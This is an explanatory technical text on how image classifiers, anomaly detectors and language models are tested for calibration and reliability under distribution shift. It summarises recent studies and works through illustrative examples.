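Minderer and colleagues also found that the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet kept that position on the shifted sets. They compared different networks, while Ovadia and colleagues compared methods of getting a confidence from a given network, so the two findings can both hold even though they seem to contradict each other.

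They also found that the upward bias of ECE on small test sets is larger when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 100%. A shift that lowers accuracy towards 50% can therefore raise the measured ECE a little even if calibration hasn't changed.

The second concerns the choice between accuracy and calibration. One model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower than another's, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. When each could pass uncertain cases to a person at a fixed cost, the more accurate model had the lower total cost as long as it passed on no more than 70% of cases. Minderer and colleagues add that the result may differ under other cost structures. Fatal errors are a likely example, because the total cost then depends on a few mistakes made at the highest confidence.

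### Newer models that start out underconfident

By 2025, some models had become underconfident on familiar photographs instead of overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which date from 2022 and 2023. On clean ImageNet, ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%), but its ECE was higher (0.094 versus 0.038) because its confidence was too low.

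The next tests used 97 shifted datasets: the 95 in ImageNet-C, plus ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. As the corruption in ImageNet-C grew more severe, ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

The newer models still made more mistakes on the changed images. Their ECE fell because a shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, and they had started with confidence to spare. Recalibration on clean images removes that reserve, as these invented figures show:

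| Images | Accuracy | Average confidence as trained | Average confidence after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted | 75% | 73% | 84% |

Without recalibration, the model is underconfident by 10 points on familiar images and 2 points on shifted ones. Recalibration makes it perfectly calibrated on familiar images but 9 points overconfident on shifted ones.

Something similar happened to EVA, whose ECE was 0.018 higher with temperature scaling than without recalibration at severity 4, and 0.034 higher at severity 5. Three other, more elaborate methods also worsened its calibration at those levels. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, while the older ResNet and Vision Transformer improved on both. A builder should therefore run the shift test with and without recalibration. If errors are fatal, it may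 be worth leaving an underconfident model as it is, even though it will pass more routine cases to a person.

Counting on this reserve in medicine would be risky. Hekler and colleagues also adapted four of the designs to breast ultrasound, children's chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. They then damaged the skin images in 15 ways, such as adding black corners and stray characters like those in clinical pictures. This time ECE rose with the error rate for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on very many similar photographs rather than from the design.

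The ranking of designs also changed. Convolutional networks were better calibrated on all four medical datasets, whereas Minderer and colleagues found some of the best calibration on photographs in networks without convolutions. Results on photographs are therefore a poor basis for choosing a medical model. The medical evidence is limited, because Hekler and colleagues tested shift on only one of the four datasets and only with synthetic damage.

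### Sixteen models for satellite images

Lehmann and colleagues tested the most recent models in these studies. They took 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and trained a simple final layer on top of each one. Eight encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. The last, a baseline, used random filters. People want to use models like these for decisions such as disaster response, but none of the 152 papers on them that Lehmann and colleagues checked reported a measure of calibration.

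On clean images, the satellite and ordinary encoders were about equally accurate and equally well calibrated. Under damage, ECE rose for both groups. These are four of the 16, averaged over four datasets:

| Encoder | Clean | Cloud, severity 3 | Cloud, severity 5 | Noise, severity 3 | Motion blur, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny (ordinary photographs) | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
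| ViT-L/16 (ordinary photographs) | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Panopticon (satellite) | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| TerraMind (satellite) | 0.027 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

Of the 16 encoders, Swin-Tiny had the worst calibration on clean images and the best under moderate cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings on clean images and at cloud severity 3 using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For ECE, τ was 0.07, which means that only about 54% of pairs of encoders stayed in the same order. For accuracy, τ was 0.39, or about 70% of pairs.

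This result is evidence against the idea that good calibration on familiar data carries over from one design to another. But all 16 encoders had a clean ECE between 0.02 and 0.064, so the models ranked on clean data differed little in calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared a much wider range of designs, including some very old ones.

The rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5 agreed much better, with a τ of 0.72. A test under moderate damage is therefore a better guide to severe damage than a test on clean images. It is less clear whether such a test helps with other kinds of damage, since Swin-Tiny was only average under motion blur.

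The satellite encoders had the higher average ECE at every severity of every type of damage. The two groups also differ in size, design and training method, so this result doesn't show that training on satellite images causes overconfidence. For instance, training on ordinary photographs often includes artificially blurring them, which may prepare a network for blur.

The usual remedies did little to improve calibration under cloud. Temperature scaling on clean images changed the satellite encoders' average ECE at cloud severity 3 from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat, but for one encoder, Prithvi, they lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 and raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. This was a weaker test of ensembles than the 2019 one because the five members shared a frozen encoder and differed only in the final layer. Replacing that layer with a Gaussian process, a model with built-in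 uncertainty, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

### Why confidence falls too slowly

The average accuracy of the 16 models fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud severity 3. Their average ECE at that severity was about 0.35, nearly all of it from overconfidence, so their average confidence was still close to 70%.

The final layer of a network explains how this can happen. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, and with two classes the confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits:

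confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3%. The gap measures how far the features lie from the boundary between the classes, not how far they lie from the training data.

Suppose a network separates ill from healthy patients by a single feature, which is +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and the logit for "ill" minus the logit for "healthy" is five times the feature. The network classifies every patient correctly, with 99.3% confidence. Then a new scanner adds 1.5 to the feature for everyone. Ill patients move to 2.5, and the network still classifies them as ill, with confidence above 99.99%. Healthy patients move to 0.5, and the network classifies them as ill too, with 92% confidence. If half the patients are ill, accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, but average confidence drops only from 99% to 96%, because the shifted features still produce large logit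 differences.

Lehmann and colleagues looked for this in real encoders and found that those whose features changed less under damage tended to be more overconfident, which at first seems to contradict it. Their measure of similarity between clean and damaged features averaged 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the others. They suggest that if the features hardly change under damage, the final layer has no signal that would lower the confidence.

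But their measure compares only how the images are arranged relative to one another, and ignores any movement they all share. In the scanner example it would give a perfect similarity of 1, even though half the answers had become wrong. The finding is therefore compatible with features that move a long way together. The evidence is also only a correlation, which was positive in all 15 combinations of damage and severity but statistically significant in six. Panopticon was among the least overconfident despite having rigid features.

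### Errors made at high confidence

A system that acts only above a confidence threshold does harm through errors above that threshold, so a shift test should count those errors directly. Lehmann and colleagues came close to this by counting the damaged images whose features had moved more than the median and which the model got wrong with confidence above 90%. These made up 9.9% of all test images on average (14% for satellite encoders and 6% for the others), or about one in five of the images whose features had moved more than the median.

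Sending low-confidence answers to a person for review does not catch these errors. On clean images, the answers left after removing the least confident 10% were more accurate than the full set. This gain shrank to zero as the damage increased, and for a few encoders the remaining answers were slightly less accurate than the full set.

Inputs from classes absent from the training data cause the same problem. In an experiment with DNA sequences instead of images, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

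These tests can reveal a dangerous model, but they are too small to show that a model is safe at a threshold like 99.99%. By the rule of three, even a perfect run on all 10,000 photographs of ImageNet-V2 would only show an error rate below about 3 in 10,000. Adding corrupted copies helps less than adding new photographs. The 95 corrupted sets that Hekler and colleagues used contain more than four million images, but all of them derive from about 45,000 photographs, so an unusual object missing from those is missing from every copy. Medical datasets can be far smaller. Even if all 780 images in the breast ultrasound set were test cases and the model made no mistakes, it could still be missing 1 cancer in every 260 scans.

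## Testing an anomaly detector on changed inputs

A builder can put an anomaly detector in front of a classifier to catch inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Detectors also work alone, for example to find cracked parts on a production line or attacks on a water plant. Real anomalies are rare and varied, so developers usually fit a detector to normal data only. The detector then scores each new case and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

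### Where the score comes from

Many detectors measure a new input's distance to stored examples. PatchCore, a common one, runs normal images through a pretrained network and stores the features of small patches. For a new image, it finds the distance from each patch to the nearest stored one and uses the largest as the score.

Other detectors learn to reconstruct normal inputs, and their score is the reconstruction error. A network trained only on intact bottles should reconstruct a cracked one badly.

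Density models estimate how common inputs of each kind are among the normal data, and flag inputs with low density. This approach can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested Glow, a neural network that computes a density for any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Glow rated the house numbers as more likely than new photographs of animals and vehicles, by an average of about 1.07 bits for each of the 3,072 values in an image. That makes a house number about 2^3,300 times as likely under the model. A detector that flagged low densities would have let nearly all the house numbers through. When a network was trained on house numbers instead, it rated the animals and vehicles as less likely.

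A biased coin shows how a foreign input can get a high density. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a trick. Any particular sequence with about 600 heads is far less likely, but there are vastly more such sequences. Images of house numbers are a bit like the run of heads, because their pixel values vary less than those of the training images and stay closer to the average. A detector could also flag unusually high densities, but it would still miss a foreign image whose density falls in the normal range.

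### Keeping a promised false-alarm rate

Calibrating a detector usually means choosing a threshold that keeps a promised false-alarm rate. The builder runs the finished detector on n normal cases that played no part in fitting it. A new case then gets a rank p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration cases score at least as high as a new case, the new case's conformal p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. Bates, Candès and colleagues studied these p-values in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-Values* (2023). If normal new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, flagging every case with a p-value of 1% or lower keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, however the scores are distributed. A shift breaks the exchangeability, though weighted p-values can sometimes correct for it. With n calibration cases,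 the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector needs at least 99 calibration cases to flag anything at the 1% level.

This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. With 99 cases, the rule flags anything that scores above all of them. If all 99 fall below the true 99th percentile of normal scores, the rule will flag more than 1% of normal cases. The chance of this is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. A builder who needs a guarantee for one particular detector therefore needs a stricter rule.

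A tolerance limit provides one. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, sorts the m calibration scores from lowest to highest and uses the r-th as the threshold, where r is the smallest rank that satisfies

P(Z ≥ m − r + 1) ≥ 0.95, with Z ~ Binomial(m, α)

Here α is the promised false-alarm rate and Z is the number of calibration scores that fall in the top α of all normal scores. With 150 normal images and a promised rate of 10%, about 15 scores should fall in the top 10%. The rule picks the ninth-highest score because the chance that at least nine scores fall in the top 10% is 97%.

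A sample of 150 images is too small to guarantee a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Even setting the threshold at the highest score gives only 78% confidence. Reaching 95% takes 299 images, the same number as an error-free test of a 1% error rate, because the calculation is the same. With 150 images, the lowest limit that can be guaranteed at 95% confidence is 1.98%.

The images must also be independent. Deng warns that images from one batch, or from one state of the machinery, may not be, so 299 photographs from three production runs could provide far less evidence than 299 independent ones.

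Some users need false-alarm rates far below 1%. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) cites a view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many for an industrial plant. By the rule of three, showing that a detector's rate is no higher than one false alarm in six months would take about eighteen months of normal operation with no false alarms.

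### The same AUROC with very different recall

A guarantee on false alarms, even when it holds, does not determine the detector's recall, the share of anomalies it catches. Deng measured both false alarms and recall on images from *ISP-AD*, a dataset of defects collected on a factory floor. Deng fitted and calibrated one detector three times, each time with a different split of the same normal images. Its average AUROC was 0.974 and varied by only about 0.006, but its recall for small defects ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% (15 to 29 of the 33 defects).

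The inputs had not changed between these runs. The threshold depends on a few of the highest normal scores, so it can vary a lot from one split to another, whereas AUROC is an average over all thresholds. A builder should therefore ask for recall at the threshold the system will use, measured over several calibration sets.

An alarm on a defective part can also have little to do with the defect. This detector raised an alarm that overlapped the defect in 68.7% of the defect images. When Deng compared the alarms with defect outlines taken from other images, the figure was still 68.0%. The detector may have responded to a region where defects tend to occur. It may also have found the real defects, since the test has little power when the defects all look alike and sit in the same place.

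### Why most alarms are false

When anomalies are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 parts is defective and the detector catches 90% of the defects. Among a million parts, 100 are defective and 999,900 are normal:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real defects flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.89% |
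| 5% | 49,995 | 90 | 0.18% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. A p-value of 1% therefore does not mean that a part has a 99% chance of being defective. Showing that a detector achieves the false-alarm rate in the first row, where about half the alarms are real, requires about 30,000 independent normal cases.

If a new lamp raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the inspectors get five times as many false alarms and find no more defects. They may well start to dismiss alarms without looking, which would lower the recall of the whole system even though the detector's own recall has not changed.

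Operators of cloud systems usually set an anomaly detector's threshold from historical data and keep it for long periods while the workload changes (Islam and Miranskyy, 2026, *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*).

### Dimming and zooming out

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested how much simple changes in lighting and camera position harm detection on MVTec LOCO, a benchmark of product images in which the anomalies are missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. For each test image, they randomly chose whether to leave it unchanged, dim it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrink it by 5%, 10% or 15%. None of these changes affects which parts are present. They computed one AUROC over the whole mixture because a deployed detector usually applies one threshold to every image.

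When the images were changed, two of the strongest detectors scored much lower, with CSAD falling from 97.7% to 68.1% and SALAD from 96.4% to 62.3%. LogSAD scored higher than both, though it had been well behind them on unchanged images.

Efe and Temizel also computed the AUROC within each changed condition and averaged the results. This separates two causes of the drop in performance. A detector may still score anomalous dark images above normal dark ones, but give all dark images higher scores than bright ones. A separate threshold for each condition can correct this, but no threshold can help if the detector ranks the dark images badly among themselves.

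| Detector | Unchanged images | Each changed condition alone | All conditions mixed | Loss that separate thresholds could repair | Loss they could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% | 6.9 points | 22.7 points |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% | 23.3 points | 10.8 points |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 77.5% | 73.9% | 3.6 points | 11.7 points |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 68.3% | 65.7% | 2.6 points | 7.1 points |

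Calibrating separately for each condition could recover most of SALAD's loss but less than half of CSAD's, although the two scored about equally well both before and after the change. Even then, SALAD would only get back to 85.6%, and this would require knowing each image's condition and having enough normal images from every condition.

An example with invented distances shows how both kinds of loss can arise. Suppose a normal image is at distance 0 from the stored examples, and a defect moves an image 3 units away. A darker lamp moves every image 4 units in a perpendicular direction. A dark normal image now scores 4, which is more than a bright defective image at 3, so no single threshold works under both lamps. A dark defective image scores √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the gap between normal and defective images has shrunk from 3 to 1, and ordinary variation between images could easily hide it.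 A separate threshold of 4.5 for dark images is in the middle of this gap but doesn't widen it.

Efe and Temizel propose a classifier that learns to tell normal images from synthetic examples of defects, instead of measuring distance from normal images. A language model lists ways a product could be wrong, and an image editor creates the examples. When the test images were changed synthetically, AUROC fell only from 93.2% to 92.5%, although the training included no dimming or zooming. This looks like a large improvement, but they did not separately test real anomalies of types missing from the list, which matter most where an unfamiliar anomaly could be fatal. They also make no claim about real changes of lighting or camera.

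### Real changes of lighting, camera and equipment

*ISP-AD* reports that most public datasets were collected under nearly ideal imaging conditions. Changing even the background can lower a detector's score. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in MVTec AD, the most widely used benchmark for industrial inspection, and the detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 points.

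*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to MVTec AD, with more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of object, including transparent and overlapping ones. The training images are all free of defects, and the test images may have lighting that does not appear in them. The main measure is AU-PRO, which is high when a detector marks each defective region while flagging few normal pixels. No method that Heckler-Kram and colleagues tested reached an average AU-PRO of 60%.

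Mixed lighting made the results worse. On the hidden test images, PatchCore's score fell from 41.9% to 35.8%, and another detector, EfficientAD, fell from 40.0% to 25.3%. *SuperAD* (2025) reports a drop of 51.1% for a third detector, MSFlow.

Lighting explains only part of the low AUROCs on this dataset. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained a reconstruction-based detector on it and got an AUROC of 63.4%, compared with 99.7% on the original MVTec AD. Under regular lighting alone, the AUROC was still only 68.2%, so most of the drop came from harder objects and defects. The AUROC for all conditions together was lower than for any single condition. This suggests that the detector's anomaly scores changed with the lighting, as SALAD's did, but the evidence is weak because each object had only 4 to 12 normal images per condition.

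*Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) tested distance-based detectors with four different pretrained networks on RobustAD, a set of photographs of metal parts, circuit boards and piled bags taken under different real conditions. The detectors lost between 20 and 45 points of AUROC on average in the conditions that clearly affected them. Adding 16 normal images from the new condition to the stored examples, without changing the networks, recovered a median of 93% to 99% of the loss, depending on the network, and at least half of it in 39 of 40 cases.

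New stored examples can do more than a new threshold because they change the order of the scores. In the lamp example, storing dark normal images brings a new dark normal image back to a distance of 0 and a dark defective one back to 3. Cao and colleagues prove that a shift loses no information if it changes all images in the same reversible way. Information disappears if the disturbance varies from image to image in the same direction as the defect. If the new lamp flickers and a defect shows up only as a darker patch, new examples may not help much.

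Sixteen images are enough to restore the ranking but too few to set a strict threshold, because at 95% confidence they can only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most about 17%. The builder would also need different images for the threshold, because the tolerance limit requires a finished detector. For a false-alarm rate of at most 1% at the same confidence, the builder would need 16 normal images to repair the detector and another 299 to calibrate it, for every new condition.

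Cao and colleagues' own method, which simulates likely changes on old images, improved AUROC on RobustAD by 2.4 points without any images from the new condition. The gain was 8.3 points with four normal images from that condition.

### When a harmless change and a fatal novelty look alike

A detector's score shows that a case is unusual but not why. Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, set a threshold that flagged 5% of normal bottle images, then added random noise to the images, and the detector flagged all of them. If each alarm sends a case to a person, the system is still safe in a sense, but the person now has to inspect every case.

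Muhamath tried to filter the effect of harmless changes out of the score, assuming that noise affects the whole image and a defect only a small area. The filter brought false alarms on the noisy bottles back to 5%. But on four other products without any noise, it cut the average AUROC from 0.989 to 0.913, because real defects can also spread across an image. On photographs of aero-engine blades under real changes of view and lighting, it raised the overall AUROC from 0.678 to 0.729 but lowered the AUROC for "breakdown", one of four defect types, from 0.889 to 0.780. A builder who checked only the overall figure would have missed this drop, even though breakdown might be the defect that causes a crash.

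A shift can make a detector miss real anomalies as well as raise false alarms. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, point out that some anomalies in changed conditions resemble the background or style of the training images, and so get low anomaly scores. Someone who monitors only the number of alarms would not notice the missed anomalies.

Recalibration can restore a detector's false-alarm rate but leave it unable to catch attacks effectively. Koistinen and colleagues trained a detector on 2015 data from a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector raised alarms for 20 of 41 staged attacks. On normal data from 2017, the false-alarm rate was about 1%, or three to four false alarms an hour. After they reset the threshold using the 2017 data, the rate stayed low on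 data from 2019, but the detector no longer caught attacks effectively. They suspect that the plant's configuration had changed, so the relations the detector had learned no longer held.

Recalibration can also make a detector miss anomalies if the calibration cases contain them. Suppose a factory gets a new lamp and a bad batch of steel in the same week. If engineers recalibrate on that week's parts without checking them, the detector will treat both changes as normal. *SPARC* (2026), a method that adapts detectors with up to eight normal images from a new setting, still improved average AUROC when three of the eight were defective. That average does not show whether the detectors could still catch defects like those three. When a missed defect can kill, someone should confirm that the calibration cases are normal without relying on the detector.

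Even perfect normal data cannot show how many anomalies a detector will miss. Two factories could make identical normal parts, so that their detectors have the same calibration scores and the same threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In one factory, every defect scores far above the threshold. In the other, the defects don't affect the features that the detector uses, so defective parts score the same as normal ones and the detector catches only 1% of them. No calculation on the normal data can distinguish the two factories. Recall can be even lower if anomalies score as more normal than normal cases do, as the house numbers did with Glow. Without some assumption about the anomalies, the only way to guarantee catching all of them is to flag everything.

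Testing a detector on known anomalies can show how often it misses them. If it catches all of 299 independent examples of one kind of crack, then at 95% confidence it misses fewer than 1% of such cracks, as long as conditions stay the same. If the lamp changed, the engineers would need to photograph cracked parts under the new lamp and test again. They can't do this for a kind of fault that nobody has seen yet.

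## Testing a language model on unfamiliar questions and tasks

People who deploy a language model hardly ever know what is in its training data, whereas the engineers who fit an anomaly detector know which images they used. Language model developers collect much of the public internet, along with books and code, and most publish little about what they kept. So nobody outside the company can tell whether a question is out of distribution, or put an upper limit on how much more common some kinds of input are in use than in training. Even someone with the data might not be able to tell whether a question is out of distribution, because its wording can be new while thousands of pages contain its answer.

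The same test can also be more familiar to some models than to others. LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks at what age the person will die. The model must also give the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The questions were new, but the correct probabilities came from published US life tables. Another language model searched the answers for signs that the tested models had used those tables, and found strong evidence in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and none of GPT-4o's.

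Testers therefore rely on changes that probably make a question less familiar:

| Change | Example | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Graduate science instead of school science | Hard questions can be familiar and easy ones new |
| Another field or language | Radiology, or the same exam in Swahili | The training data may contain plenty of it |
| Events after training | An election later than the newest training data | The test expires with the next model, and a search tool fills the gap |
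| Conflicting evidence | A correct passage plus a misleading sentence | Real documents conflict in messier ways |
| Long tasks | Repairing a fault in a large program | The agent may fail because of the length, not the novelty |

In a shift test for images, the tester changes one thing about the image without changing the right answer. The closest equivalent for a language model is adding a misleading sentence to the prompt, but most published measurements use harder questions or long tasks instead.

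### Five ways to get a confidence

**Token probabilities** give a confidence directly if the answer is a single token, such as the letter "B". For a free-text answer, the confidence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 95% each gets 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and a longer answer with the same probability per token gets less, even if both are right. The probability of an answer is also split among its different wordings. A more basic problem is that token probabilities measure how likely the text is to continue with those words, so a false claim that many people repeat may get a high probability.

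**A stated number** needs only an extra line in the prompt asking for a percentage. The model writes this number as text, so it need not match the token probabilities. On LifeEval, 91% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. A model that uses only multiples of 5% cannot express a threshold like 99.99%. A single number also doesn't show why confidence is low. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) considers agents, which are language models that act in a loop using tools such as a web browser. An agent's confidence may be low because the next action is difficult, or because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size. Asking the user helps only in the second case.

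In a **true-or-false self-check**, the model answers a question, and then a second prompt shows it the question with that answer and asks whether the answer is true. The confidence is the probability of the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues tested this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer, but the same model does the checking, so a gap in knowledge that caused an error may also keep the model from detecting it.

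Michael and colleagues ran a similar check that asked for confidence as a percentage. They gave each model a short passage, a question and an answer, and falsely told it the answer was its own. About 52% of the answers were right. Average confidence was 54% for o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, so how well this check works varies widely between models.

**Agreement among repeated samples** requires some randomness in how the software picks each token, and a rule for when two answers match. In free text, two answers can match in meaning but not in wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning. In its simplest form it is

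H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose ten answers all have different wordings, but six mean 1912, three mean 1913 and one means 1921. The entropy over wordings is 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples, and the entropy over meanings is 0.90. If all ten meant 1912, it would be 0.

An entropy of 0 shows only that the model is consistent, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also has an entropy of 0. Even 20 identical answers show only, at 95% confidence, that the model gives a different answer less than 14% of the time.

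**A trained probe** is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the question. The probe is trained on many questions for which the correctness of the model's answer is known. It can use information that doesn't appear in the model's text, but it may also fail when the inputs change. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of questions, but they were less well calibrated there.

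In practice, the confidence that the model states is often the only measure available. Matsnev notes that most commercial interfaces provide neither token probabilities nor activations, and that repeated sampling is too slow and expensive for long tasks. With 20 samples per step, an agent that takes 50 steps needs 1,000 calls to the model.

### Before and after post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of a text, and the training rewards it according to the probability it gave the correct token. This tends to produce calibrated token probabilities, at least on text like the training data. In post-training, people or automated graders score the model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This second stage doesn't reward calibration unless the developer adds a reward for it.

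Kadavath and colleagues found that large pre-trained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt presented the options in a suitable format. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less well calibrated.

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 on part of MMLU before post-training and 0.074 after it. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who score answers may prefer confident ones, which could also raise stated confidence. In the three later models for which they had both measures, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

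Further training can reverse the relationship between token probabilities and success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tested a small agent, with 7 billion parameters, on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. At first, the entropy of the agent's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence, which had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.58. After Hathidara trained the agent to state better confidence estimates, the AUROC of the token entropy was 0.40 in the text games and 0.43 in shopping, which is worse than guessing, because the token probabilities had become most extreme on steps that led to failure. A builder who relies on token probabilities should retest them after every model update.

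### Confidence moves less than difficulty

Across six sets of questions, the 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested had an average stated confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. These averages combine cases of large overconfidence and large underconfidence. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 90% confidence and 38% accuracy. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, o3 averaged 76% confidence and 98% accuracy.

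The pattern is clearest on LifeEval, where the kind of question stays the same and only the difficulty changes. When the guess had to be within one year of the truth, average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability of being right was 9.6%. When the guess could be off by 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The chance of being right rose by 82 points, while confidence rose by only 46. Claude Haiku 3 was the weakest case, with confidence that hardly depended on difficulty.

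Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. Part of the explanation is statistical. If confidence follows the chance of being right only loosely, it varies less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Similarly, the image classifiers' accuracy fell much further than their confidence under cloud. A builder therefore can't treat a model's underconfidence on easy questions as a safety margin for hard ones.

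Reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Memorization of the life tables may explain some of this difference, but probably not all, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.040 even though almost none of its answers showed strong evidence of using the tables.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents with tools. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.12 on short factual questions, 0.45 on graduate-level science and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.66 on all three, so even where calibration looked acceptable, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

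### Dangerous errors in radiology

Most tests treat all wrong answers alike. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, counted the dangerous ones separately. They used 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. Before any model answered, a radiologist marked 289 of the 865 options as high-risk, meaning that acting on them could plausibly lead to harm, delay or serious mismanagement. Then 34 publicly released models, with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, answered every question under six conditions:

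- **Closed-book:** the question and its options, with no other help.
- **Clean evidence:** a short explanation by the radiologist, who knew the right answer.
- **Conflict evidence:** the same explanation with one distracting sentence added.
- **Standard retrieval:** passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.
- **Agentic retrieval:** a report based on a search of Radiopaedia in several steps.
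- **Maximum context:** as many retrieved passages as the model could take in.

Wind and colleagues measured confidence by putting each question to a model repeatedly. The measure is 100% if the model always picks the same option, and falls as its choices spread out. It describes stability and is not a calibrated probability of being right, so one can't compare it with accuracy to see whether a model is overconfident. But one can check whether it is lower for dangerous answers than for correct ones. The table gives shares of all questions, averaged over the 34 models:

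| Condition | Correct answers | High-risk errors | High-risk errors with confidence of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

In the closed-book condition, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues conclude that such gaps are too small for confidence to serve as a filter. The averages alone don't prove this, because if every correct answer had a confidence of 95% and every high-risk error 88%, a threshold of 90% would separate them perfectly.

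The last column is better evidence. If a hospital sent every answer with a confidence below 80% to a radiologist, the radiologist would not see about two thirds of the high-risk errors made closed-book, or more than three quarters of those made with agentic retrieval. A stricter threshold might catch more errors but would mean more referrals, and no threshold can catch an error that the model repeats every time.

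The models answered more questions correctly with agentic retrieval than with standard retrieval, but they also made more high-risk errors with high confidence. Compared with the closed-book condition, agentic retrieval increased these errors in 18 of the 34 models and reduced them in 14. All models received the same report on a given question, so a misleading report could have pushed them towards the same wrong option.

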